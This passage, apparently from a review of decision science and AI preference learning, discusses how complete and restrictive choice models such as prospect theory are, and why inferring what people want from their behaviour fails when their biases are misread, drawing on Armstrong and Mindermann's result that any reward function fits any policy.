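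Short models did less well on two other tasks. In one, people played simple games with three possible moves, once each and without practice. The model assumed that some players move at random and that others respond as well as they can to less sophisticated players. In practice, it always predicted the move with the highest average payoff against a random opponent. It was 67% or 68% complete on two large sets of games, and 97% complete on games where that move was much better than the next best. It was still wrong 28% of the time in those games, but the lookup table was wrong 27% of the time because players chose different moves.

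In the other task, people tried to imitate eight tosses of a fair coin, and the models predicted the eighth toss from the first seven. Two published models of the belief that streaks tend to reverse were only 10% and 14% complete. Those models were short, but another short description predicted much better. A table with eight entries, one for each possible number of heads in the first seven tosses, was 59% complete.

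### Would the model have fitted anything?

Prospect theory might have scored 95% because people value gambles that way, or because its curves are flexible enough to fit almost any set of answers. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, separate these explanations by fitting models to invented data. They generated 100 random sets of prices for 25 lotteries. Each price had to lie between the lottery's two prizes, and improving a prize or the chance of the better one could not lower the price. They then fitted each model to each set.

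A model's *restrictiveness* is its remaining error on such data divided by the naive rule's error, averaged over all the sets. The score is 0 for a model that fits everything and 1 for a model that never improves on the naive rule.

| Version of prospect theory | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value curve and two weighting parameters | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Value curve and one weighting parameter | 0.84 | 0.43 |
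| Two weighting parameters only | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Value curve only (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |

A good model scores well on both measures. The lookup table is perfectly complete but would have fitted any answers, so we learn nothing about people from its success. Expected value rules out almost all possible answers, including the ones people give. Full prospect theory falls in between. It achieves 71% of the possible improvement on random data and 95% on real data, so it has captured something about people, but less than we would think from the 95% alone. Dropping the value curve lowers completeness by 4 percentage points and makes the model much more restrictive.

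These scores depend on which invented data the researchers count as conceivable. Small changes in how they drew the random prices moved the full version's restrictiveness between 0.17 and 0.41. It was 0.50 on a set of lotteries with three outcomes. Models of games were far more restrictive with equally few parameters, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much a model rules out.

Fudenberg and colleagues leave it to the analyst to weigh fit against flexibility. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, combines the two in a single number, the description length. In his version, a model that could have fitted many different data sets takes more bits to use, because its code has to reserve short messages for all of them. He compares two models with two parameters each. One model bends the utility curve, and the other bends the probability weights. For 50 simulated lotteries,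 the penalty for flexibility is 2.7 bits for the utility model and 7.4 bits for the weighting model. When the utility model had generated the data, description length identified it 99% of the time, while standard criteria that count parameters did so only 48% of the time.

Cueva then reanalysed the Zurich students one by one, using rules that do convert values back into money. The shortest description used a single weighting parameter for 86 of the 179 students and two for another 56. Only 15 needed the full prospect theory, while 11 fitted expected utility and 9 fitted expected value. This supports the earlier finding that weighting matters more than the value curve. However, when models were chosen by how well they predicted held-out answers, the full theory was the best model for 78 students. The full theory shortens a student's description only if it fits the 50 answers about 17 bits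 better than the one-parameter model does. Someone who only wants good predictions may reasonably accept the longer model.

His reanalysis of a cooperation experiment shows how much a description can depend on allowing for mistakes. Each of 96 people wrote down one of eight possible plans for a Prisoner's Dilemma played in turns. The best of five theories assumed that people partly consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do. This theory made the record 7% longer than a plain list of the plans when it didn't allow for mistakes, but 11% shorter than the list when it allowed for them with softmax choice.

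All these tests let the researcher choose parameters after seeing some of the answers. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, tests how well theories predict with parameter values taken from earlier studies. On gain lotteries from the same source, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had with fitted parameters. Expected utility kept 85%, but its fitted completeness was lower than prospect theory's. Disappointment aversion, in which outcomes below a gamble's overall worth get extra weight, kept only 3%.

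Einsiedler also finds that the formulas alone rule out little conceivable behaviour, but that adding the usual parameter values rules out most of what they allow. Much of prospect theory's content therefore lies in estimates like 0.88 and 0.61. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) suggests that models must trade completeness against restrictiveness. In Einsiedler's comparison, that trade-off disappears when each theory is given its usual parameter values, and prospect theory does at least as well as its two rivals on both measures.

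### Ten thousand choices

Fifty lotteries may be too few to reveal what a theory misses. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier set. They then used neural networks to search for the best theory of each type. In the expected utility version, for example, a network could learn any utility curve, but the model had to multiply utilities by probabilities and choose by softmax. They removed such constraints one at a time until a network could combine the numbers from both gambles in any way.

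| Model | Share of problems where it picks the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory with learned curves | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.8% |

Which model predicted best depended on the amount of data. With as few problems as earlier experiments had used, theories designed by people predicted best. The learned utility curve overtook the hand-made ones after about a quarter of the data, and the unconstrained network predicted best only with much more. Of two versions of prospect theory, the revised 1992 version predicted better on small samples, while a simpler version did slightly better on the full set. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychologists' theories may be simple partly because the data were too scarce to support more complex ones.

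Twenty-one other published theories, some designed to handle context, did no better than prospect theory. The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the gamble offered beside it. Expected utility and prospect theory don't allow this, because they value each gamble separately before comparing the two.

Peterson and colleagues built the *mixture of theories* to fix the failures they found in the older theories. It contains two utility curves, one with loss aversion and one that treats gains and losses alike, and two weighting curves, one that exaggerates small probabilities and one that leaves them unchanged. Small networks take both gambles as input and set how much of each curve to use, based mainly on the best and worst outcomes and how widely the outcomes vary. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model skips this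 calculation and predicts that people choose the worse gamble at a small, fixed rate.

The mixture explains why the version of prospect theory that the networks learned overweighted small probabilities much less than most studies report. People exaggerate small probabilities in some problems but not in others, and a single weighting curve has to average over both.

Most of these results concern what the majority chose. Peterson and colleagues also adjusted the mixture to individual participants, and it predicted their other choices modestly better than the best standard form of prospect theory, with a mean squared error of 0.058 compared with 0.063.

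### Predicting without a theory of choice

Recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one trial to the next, can predict repeated choices without a formula for value. In *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020) trained such networks on 168,386 decisions from repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and on data from a gambling task. The networks predicted choices better than earlier methods did.

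In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues applied the idea to much of experimental psychology. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on written transcripts of 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models. It also predicted choices well when the experiments' cover stories or tasks were changed.

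Centaur's critics mostly object to what Binz and colleagues conclude from its match with human behaviour. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which raises theoretical concerns about the model, Binz and colleagues regard Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition and treat the match as a sign that it works as people do. In Dennett's dot pictures, two quite different processes produced similar bars, so similar behaviour doesn't establish that. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding found that Centaur often still predicted well after they removed or replaced the instructions for a task.

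The second result does not prove that Centaur ignores a task's instructions, because people's earlier answers help to predict their later ones whatever the instructions were. The digit test is more damaging to Centaur as a theory of the mind, because limited memory is among the best-established facts about people. It matters less if Centaur is only meant to predict choices in experiments like those it was trained on. In Centaur's favour, Binz and colleagues report that the extra training brought its internal activity closer to recordings of human brains. But any two systems that track the same features of a task may resemble each other to some extent.

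Centaur is also far from a short description. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, published in *Nature* the same year, Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar fitted networks with only one to four units to the choices of individual people and animals in six tasks where the subjects learned from rewards. These networks often predicted better than the classical models and as well as much larger networks, which suggests that short models can predict well on these tasks when their form is less restricted. A network with one unit stores the past as a single number, so a researcher can plot exactly how each reward changes it.

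### What a short model gives up

On Peterson and colleagues' problems, prospect theory correctly predicts the majority's choice 2.5 percentage points less often than the unconstrained network. Prospect theory achieves 93% of the network's improvement over random guessing, which would be right half the time, and expected utility achieves 90%. Random guessing is easier to beat than the expected value rule used as the baseline for the Zurich lotteries, and a better network may exist. For risky choices with stated odds, then, models built from a few curves can predict most of what anyone has managed to predict.

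The remaining error is mostly noise in some tasks and includes missing structure in others. Short models capture almost all the structure in the average price of a two-outcome lottery. For choices between gambles, they miss a small but systematic part, much of which comes from people comparing the options with each other. In the coin-tossing task, the published models missed most of the structure. A low score for a short model therefore doesn't show that people are unpredictable, or that only a long model would do better.

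The flexible models can also lose their advantage when conditions change. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) found that economic models predicted certainty equivalents in new groups of people more reliably than black-box machine learning did. A network may learn habits specific to one group, which a formula with three or four parameters is less able to fit.

The most accurate predictors don't have to contain preferences. A network is trained only to match choices, so it approximates the person's policy, and it can do that without ranking any outcomes. The unconstrained network for gambles may not assign each gamble a single value, because the effect of each prize can change with the alternative. An analyst could still fit a utility curve to the network's predictions, but the curve would be the analyst's addition and would fit less well than the network.

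The one-unit networks show the same problem in its simplest form. Suppose a network's number rises whenever a man presses the left button and wins, and the network predicts that he is more likely to press left again when the number is higher. A researcher might label the number the value he expects from the left button. If it also rises a little when he presses left and wins nothing, the researcher might call it a habit, or a belief that a win is now due. The network's predictions are the same whichever of the three labels the researcher chooses.

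## What goes wrong when the model of a person's mistakes is wrong?

The choice between these labels matters for working out what the man values, though not for predicting his next button press. A model can predict nearly everything a person does and still be wrong about what the person wants.

### Nine days to finish a task

Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. The work has a utility of −1. Finishing brings a reward R some time later, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. She waits eight days and does the work on the ninth. An observer knows how much she dislikes the work and tries to infer R.

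A perfectly rational Alice would do the task on the first day, or never if R were too small to justify the work. A hyperbolic discounter can wait until the last day even if she cares a great deal about the reward. For example, if R is 6 and arrives three days after she does the work, and her k is 1, then working today is worth −1 + 6/4 = 0.5 to her, without the tiny penalty. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 6/5 = 0.7, so she puts it off. She makes the same comparison every day until the last, when she works because the only alternative is to give up the reward, and 0.5 is better than 0.

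Steinhardt and Evans compared two observers who infer R from Alice's choices. The first assumes that she plans optimally, with an unknown amount of softmax noise. After six days, he is very confident that R is smaller than the effort. When Alice finishes on the last day, his estimate returns to roughly where it began, because he can explain the whole sequence only by supposing that her choices are very noisy, and very noisy choices are weak evidence about R. The second observer also allows for hyperbolic discounting and never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

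A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose Alice is equally likely to care about the task or not, and equally likely to be careful or erratic. Each day, a careful Alice has a 99.9% chance of doing what is best for her, which is to work if she cares and wait if she doesn't. An erratic Alice has a 50% chance of working either way. The observer who allows for discounting adds a third type, as likely as each of the other two. On each of the first eight days, this type has a 99.9% chance of waiting, whether or not she cares. On the last day, she has a 99.9% chance of working if she cares and of waiting if she doesn't.

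| What Alice has done | Probability that she cares, assuming only noise | Probability that she cares, allowing for discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Waited 1 day | 25% | 38% |
| Waited 3 days | 10% | 35% |
| Waited 6 days | 1.5% | 34% |
| Waited 8 days | 0.4% | 33% |
| Worked on day 9 | 40% | 99.6% |

The observer who assumes that Alice's mistakes are only random noise is most confident just before she proves him wrong. If he were helping her and acted on day six, he might cancel the task to spare her the trouble.

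Adding a bias to the model helps only if it is close to the bias the person has. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who blames hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A helper who believed this might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

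### Right 99 days out of 100

The observer can at least tell from Alice's last day that something is wrong with his model. Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 days correctly. An observer who understands her goal but wrongly expects her to take two days off predicts only 98 correctly.

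Choosing the shortest description may not help. Recording one exception in 100 days takes about 8 bits, so the account that mentions her goal is shorter overall only if stating the goal adds less than that. Over ten such projects the exceptions would take about 81 bits, so stating the goal could add nearly that much and still give the shorter total. But Steinhardt and Evans point out that internet companies mostly have short records of many people, and that even their long records leave out what happens offline. A log may record a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the internship that followed.

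More detailed predictions might reveal the difference, since someone studying for an exam will probably skip the chapters it doesn't cover. Steinhardt and Evans find this objection reasonable but not decisive. For example, linguistic theory treats sentences as trees, yet models that treated text as a plain sequence of words had predicted the next word better than models with trees built in. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to what a person wants and concentrating on getting those right.

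Milli and Dragan (2019) prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that one model can predict behaviour better than another yet be worse for inferring preferences. Their proof uses nine observations, which could be orders in a café. Of three people who prefer tea, two order tea and one orders water. Of six who prefer coffee, four order coffee and two order water. Ruth's model gives everyone a two-thirds chance of ordering their favourite and a one-third chance of ordering water, which matches the proportions in the orders exactly. Ben's model is the same for people who prefer tea, but it gives people who prefer coffee a two-thirds chance of ordering water. Ruth's model makes the nine orders four times as probable as Ben's does.

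Now suppose both observers assume that tea and coffee drinkers are equally common. When someone orders water, Ruth thinks the person is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, while Ben thinks the chance that they prefer coffee is two-thirds. Two of the three people who ordered water prefer coffee. Ben therefore gives the nine people's true preferences a combined probability of 14.8%, compared with Ruth's 12.5%.

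Ben wins only because his mistake cancels another one. Both observers assumed that half the people prefer coffee, when two-thirds do. With the right proportions, Ruth would do better. The result for the 99 dull days doesn't depend on such a coincidence, because both accounts of the person's preferences agree on nearly all the days an observer has to predict.

### When small errors stay small

Nobody has a perfect model of how people make mistakes, so it matters whether a nearly correct model is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in the worst case it isn't. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, an observer's model can be arbitrarily close to a person's actual policy and still lead the observer to infer a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible.

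Their construction works roughly like this. Suppose a woman can set a dimmer switch anywhere from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). She likes the dark, but wildly overrates settings extremely close to 1. This band of settings is so narrow that she almost never chooses one in it, so a model that omits her mistake describes her policy almost perfectly. Yet she is more likely to choose any exact setting inside the band than any outside it. If an observer using that model sees her only once, when she has chosen a setting in the band, he concludes that she loves bright light. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the mistake has to affect exactly the choices the observer happens to see.

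They also prove a reassuring result, which needs two conditions. An observer with the correct model must be able to find a unique reward from the data. And if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. This must hold for every action, both in the person's real policy and in the observer's model. Then

expected value of (inferred reward − true reward)² ≤ (2/c) × D

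where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the observer's model of it, averaged over the situations she gets into.

With plenty of data, the reason is simple. The observer picks the reward that makes the person's behaviour most probable under his model. At the true reward, the model's average log probability is D below that of her real policy, and no reward can raise it above her real policy's. The reward he picks therefore has an average log probability at most D higher than the true one. The curve of average log probability peaks at the reward he picks and bends by at least c, so if the true reward is a distance x away, its average log probability is at least cx²/2 lower. This means cx²/2 can't exceed D.

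For softmax choice between two options with an α of 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. Suppose D is 0.01. If the observer considers only rewards for which p is at most 80%, c is 0.16 and his error is at most about 0.35. If he also considers rewards for which p reaches 99%, c is about 0.01 and his error could be as large as 1.4. The guarantee is therefore weak for people whose choices may be nearly certain.

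The condition on the curve means that if an action becomes less likely as a reward rises, it can't become more likely again as the reward rises further. For example, making chocolate more attractive should never make someone switch back to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a small maze that breaks this condition, because moving up is best if the reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The Sophisticated agent near the donut shop also breaks it, because she takes the short route only if the café is worth less than 12 or more than 18.

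Hong and colleagues prove that, for two biases, short-sightedness and false beliefs about what one's actions will do, D grows at most in proportion to the size of the bias. But the multipliers can be enormous. The multiplier for false beliefs is about 75,000 with the settings of their mazes, so their experiments are more informative than these bounds.

In three mazes, simulated people could stop at a nearby reward of 1 or risk falling into lava on the way to a goal worth 3. Some underestimated the 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction, and others were short-sighted. An observer who ignored these biases misjudged the goal's value, and the error grew with D, but less than proportionally. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the location of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged their engines, and others had not finished learning the game.

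Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate ten human players, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The observer's error shrank as the researchers moved the observer's model step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation. This is encouraging, but the observer had only one number to infer in each test, and the "human" policy was a blend of ten people's play. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the guarantee where its condition fails could be catastrophically wrong without knowing it.

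### When a bias reveals more than rationality

D measures how far an observer's model is from the truth. Even with a perfect model, the observer can learn only as much as the person's behaviour reveals, and a biased person's behaviour may reveal more than a rational person's.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars whether or not she cares much about speed. A short-sighted driver also merges if she cares little about speed, but if she cares a lot, she goes off the road to overtake the car in front. There were four possible reward functions, so an observer needed 2 bits of information to identify the right one. The observer got 1 bit from watching a driver who looked three steps ahead, and less than 0.01 bits from watching one who looked seven steps ahead.

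Random errors can be informative too. A perfectly rational person takes the better of two options whether it is better by 1 or by 2. Someone who chooses by softmax with an α of 1 takes it 73% of the time when it is better by 1 and 88% of the time when it is better by 2, so an observer who knows α can eventually tell the cases apart. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems of this kind, an observer can work out a softmax chooser's complete reward function from her policy but can learn nothing about a rational person's reward function this way.

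They also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random decision problems. For seven of the kinds, the most informative degree of irrationality made the reward easier to infer than rational behaviour did, but many other degrees made it harder. For the eighth, a distortion of gains and losses like the one in prospect theory, no degree they tried made it easier.

The advantage also disappears if the observer has the wrong model of the person's mistakes. When he treated systematic biases as softmax noise, he could end up further from the truth than if he had never watched the person. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a larger one further off, and he will conclude that she hardly values the larger one more. Knowing the type of bias without its exact strength was often enough to do better, and even confusing two forms of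 short-sightedness was better than assuming noise.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because they saw no way to check inferences about what real people want. An experimenter would first have to assume something about a real person's biases to know what that person wants, and wouldn't notice if the assumption was wrong.

### Learning the bias from behaviour

Assuming the wrong bias can do a lot of damage, so an observer could try to learn the bias from data instead. Shah and colleagues had tried this two years earlier by training a neural network to act as the planner, using 8,000 demonstrations by simulated people in small mazes. Some of these people gave in to temptation, some were short-sighted, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type came with and without softmax noise.

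No amount of behaviour can determine both the planner and the reward function without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that each person plans the same way in all similar mazes. In one version, the network also learned from 7,000 mazes with known rewards. In another, it started as a nearly rational planner and then adjusted to the data. They scored each method by how much of the available reward someone would collect by planning perfectly for the inferred reward function.

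| Method | Average over all simulated people | Tempted (Naive), without noise | Tempted (Naive), with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 67.0% | 86.4% | 52.8% |
| Network that assumes softmax choice | 79.7% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 89.5% | 91.1% | 98.5% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal planning | 71.9% | 96.1% | 47.7% |

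Among the networks, learning the bias worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. But networks plan imprecisely. When the simulated person was fully rational, the exact calculation scored 98.1% and the network that learned from known rewards scored 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss of precision far outweighs the benefit of learning. Their full results are more mixed, because the exact calculation did better only when the simulated people chose without much noise. The exact calculation could do well despite ignoring temptation, probably because a person who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, whatever route she took.

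Their results also include an extreme case of a method that predicted moves well but inferred rewards badly. A network that didn't start out as a nearly rational planner predicted 72.4% of a rational person's moves in new mazes, more than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless, scoring 2.6%. The exact calculation scored 98.1% on rewards but predicted only 25.7% of the moves. How accurately a method predicts moves is a poor guide to how well it infers rewards here, partly because several moves are often equally good.

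Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between assuming a specific bias and learning everything from data. Several later models take this approach by fixing the form of a limitation and estimating its strength. Jacob and colleagues (2023) inferred how much computation people use, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) inferred what drivers tend to overlook, and Zhu and colleagues (2025) inferred how fast an agent forgets. This approach fits Chan and colleagues' finding that the right type of bias is often enough, but an observer still has to choose the type.

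### People who are trying to teach

A person may act differently when she knows that someone is learning from her. Milli and Dragan give the example of a woman who can walk home over grass or along a pavement. If walking on the grass is allowed and she only wants to get home, she is equally likely to take either. If she also wants to show an observer that the grass is allowed, she will walk on it.

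Suppose the observer at first thinks there is a 50% chance that walking on the grass is allowed, and then sees her take the pavement. If he assumes she is just walking home, that chance falls to one in three. If he assumes she is teaching, he concludes that it isn't allowed. So he can draw too weak a conclusion from someone who is teaching, or too strong a conclusion from someone who isn't.

Milli and Dragan prove that mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person is never the worse mistake, as long as the person and the observer both benefit from accurate inferences. The proof compares three pairs of situations:

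- An observer who takes a teacher for an ordinary person does at least as well as he would with an ordinary person, because teaching consists of acting in a way that helps such an observer.
- With an ordinary person, an observer who knows that she is ordinary does at least as well as one who thinks she is teaching.
- With a teacher, an observer who knows that she is teaching does at least as well as one who doesn't.

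The first two comparisons together give the result. The third implies that he does best of all when she teaches and he knows it.

This last prediction failed with real people. Milli and Dragan used data from an experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people walked through grids of coloured tiles to a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or cost points. Some participants knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus if the learner later succeeded. These participants often visited several safe colours and walked in loops over them. Yet an observer who assumed they were teaching identified the colours that cost points slightly less often than one who assumed they were not, although the difference was not statistically significant.

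Part of the reason may be that not everyone taught. The teaching model described only 70% of these participants better than the ordinary model did. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the observer who expected teaching fell to 90%, while the other observer's hardly changed. The observer who expected teaching was still more accurate, so the participants must have departed from the teaching model in other ways too. A model that mixed both kinds of behaviour predicted the participants' moves far better than either model alone, but it did not improve the observer's inferences.

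Asking people to compare two courses of action also requires a model of how they answer. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the one that collects more reward while it lasts. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) object that this ignores where each course of action leads. Most people would prefer a car that has just escaped with a scrape to one speeding towards a wall, even though only the first has lost any reward so far.

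Knox and colleagues propose that people compare *regret*, the amount by which someone's actions fall short of the best available ones. Suppose every step towards a goal has a reward of −1. Two steps in the right direction and two in the wrong direction both total −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the right direction 98% of the time. The regret model predicted real people's comparisons in a grid world better than the usual model did, but it assumes that people can recognise the best actions when they see them.

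### People who are still learning

People also make mistakes because they haven't yet found out what they like. Someone who watches films from every genre for a few months may be exploring, and an observer who assumes she already knows her tastes will misread them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about such a person when she sees the rewards of her actions but he sees only the actions.

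The theory covers two kinds of learner. A *no-regret learner* has an average regret per choice that shrinks towards zero over time, and the theory assumes nothing else about how she chooses. A *softmax learner* chooses by softmax from her current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true values.

| What the observer wants to infer | No-regret learner | Softmax learner |
|---|---|---|
| An option nearly as good as the best | Possible | Bound conjectured |
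| The probabilities with which a softmax chooser would take each option | Impossible | Bound conjectured |
| The reward of every option | Impossible | Possible |

When the person is a no-regret learner, the observer can do nearly as well as she does just by assuming that her latest choice is her favourite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, his total regret is at most 1 more than hers. If her choices also affect which situation she faces next, he applies the rule separately in each situation, and his total regret exceeds hers by at most the number of situations.

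To prove the impossibility results, Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a learner who always takes the same option. She has no regret if only that option is worth anything, or if all the options are equally good. She behaves the same way in both cases, so however long an observer watches, any guess he makes about the options' values will be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one case.

A softmax learner keeps choosing the worse options sometimes, and the observer can use the frequencies to work out how much worse they are. Suppose a woman with an α of 1 would eventually choose thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and dramas 10%. Thrillers are then worth ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.95 more to her than dramas. If she explores all three genres equally for her first 100 films and then chooses by those percentages, the observer estimates this difference as 1.68 after 1,000 films and 1.92 after 10,000.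 His average error is guaranteed to go to zero in the long run, but watching 10,000 films would take her 27 years at one a night.

Accurate reward estimates also give accurate choice probabilities and a nearly optimal choice of option, so the conjectures in the table are about how quickly the errors in these two shrink. The guarantee for rewards holds only if the observer knows α and the learner has tried every option at least once, and it is weaker when she rarely chooses some options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that softmax learners are not realistic models of people with limited abilities, because the learners' estimates eventually become perfect. If the woman never gave dramas a fair chance and settled on a mistaken estimate of them, the observer would infer that estimate and treat it as her taste.

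## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from the mistakes they make?

Limited data made it harder for the observers in the last section to notice that they had the wrong model of someone's mistakes. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, imagines an observer without that limit, who has unlimited computing power and a person's complete policy, which is a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer's task is to use this table to work out roughly what the person wants. Christiano calls this the *easy goal inference problem* and considers it wide open.

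### Why a complete record is not enough

The observer can already predict everything the woman will do, so he could imitate her perfectly, including her mistakes. To help her do better than she would alone, he has to know which parts of her policy to keep and which to correct. He can't know this without a model of her errors, so Christiano thinks that inferring goals depends mostly on this model. Predicting her behaviour more accurately wouldn't show which model is right, because a model in which her evening cigarette is a lapse and one in which it is a pleasure can both reproduce the whole table.

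A crude model of errors may be good enough for a narrow task. Someone driving across town mostly goes the right way, so an observer can treat a wrong turn as noise. Christiano doubts that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that it would help to ask what the human brain is optimising, because the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what the observer is looking for.

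Assuming that people have limited computing power helps separate preferences from mistakes only if we also assume that easy choices reveal preferences better than hard ones do. Suppose a woman will lose a foot if she gets a distant digit of pi wrong, and she gets it wrong. An observer who thinks she can calculate anything concludes that she wanted to lose the foot. An observer who allows for her limits looks instead at what she does when someone simply asks whether she wants to keep it. The second approach is sensible, but behaviour alone can't justify it, because a record of both choices doesn't show which one was the mistake.

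### Any reward function fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann formalise this difficulty. They call a planner and a reward function *compatible* with a policy π if together they produce π. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that makes the two compatible. The proof takes one line, because a planner can return π whatever reward function it receives. They also prove that any planner able to produce π is compatible with it for some reward function. Knowing someone's whole policy therefore rules out no reward functions, and rules out only the planners that could never produce that policy.

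Bayes' rule does not get around this. To use it, the observer needs the probability of the policy given each reward function:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, and P(p) is how plausible each planner was to begin with. We cannot learn P(p) by observing more behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without a further assumption.

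They also ask how badly a helper could do if he knew nothing about the reward function. Suppose he chooses a woman's dinner on ten evenings, and she values either salad at 1 and cake at −1, or the reverse. His regret is either 0 or 20 if he serves salad every time, and 10 in both cases if he alternates. For any plan, the regret under a reward function and the regret under its negative add up to the gap between the best and worst possible totals, so he always risks at least half of the largest possible regret.

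Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved this result about regret in 2017 for a helper who sees a corrupted version of the true rewards. A reviewer of an earlier draft for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018) thought applying it to preferences took little extra work. The reviewer thought the more important contribution was the argument that favouring simple explanations doesn't help.

### Salad in the morning, cake in the evening

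Suppose that every morning a woman buys a salad for dinner, and every evening she leaves it in the fridge and eats cake. Many people would say that she wants to be healthy and gives in to temptation. Hyperbolic discounting can produce this behaviour. Say cake is worth 6 to her when she eats it, salad is worth 10 the next morning because she feels better, and her k is 1. In the morning, the salad is worth 10/3 = 3.33 and the cake is worth 6/2 = 3, so she buys the salad. By the evening, the salad is worth 10/2 = 5 and the cake is worth 6, so she eats the cake. If she is Naive, she doesn't predict this and buys another salad the next day.

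Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other pairs that fit any policy, which they call *degenerate*. The table applies them to this woman.

| Pair | Reward function | Planner | What a helper would do to maximise her reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 6 for cake, 10 for feeling better after salad | Naive hyperbolic discounting | Get her to eat the salad |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Buys salad and eats cake whatever the reward function | Nothing in particular |
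| Greedy | 1 for buying salad in the morning and for eating cake in the evening, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Leave her routine exactly as it is |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for buying salad in the morning and for eating cake in the evening, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Stop her from doing either |

Observing her for longer would not rule out the degenerate pairs. Suppose a doctor's warning would make her give up cake for a month. Under the sensible pair, she does this because she wants to be healthy. But the degenerate pairs also fit, because her complete policy already includes what she would do after such a warning. The greedy pair's reward function gives her 1 for eating salad during that month, and the indifferent planner returns the whole policy.

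### Why simplicity does not rule them out

The degenerate pairs look contrived, and scientists often reject contrived explanations by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by program length (Kolmogorov complexity). They show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be:

1. Take the shortest program for any pair compatible with the woman's policy. Suppose it is 1,000,000 bits long.
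2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The program now produces her policy.
3. Add an instruction to turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, this instruction is "return this policy for every reward function, and set all rewards to 0". For the greedy pair, it is "give a reward of 1 for doing what this policy does, and choose the action with the highest immediate reward".

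If the added instructions take 100 bits, the degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits, so it is at most 100 bits longer than the simplest possible pair.

The lengths depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language where the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if conversions like those in steps 2 and 3 never add more than c bits. These conversions are short in ordinary programming languages. For example, finding the action with the highest reward needs little more than a loop and a comparison. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and Armstrong and Mindermann leave how small c should be to intuition.

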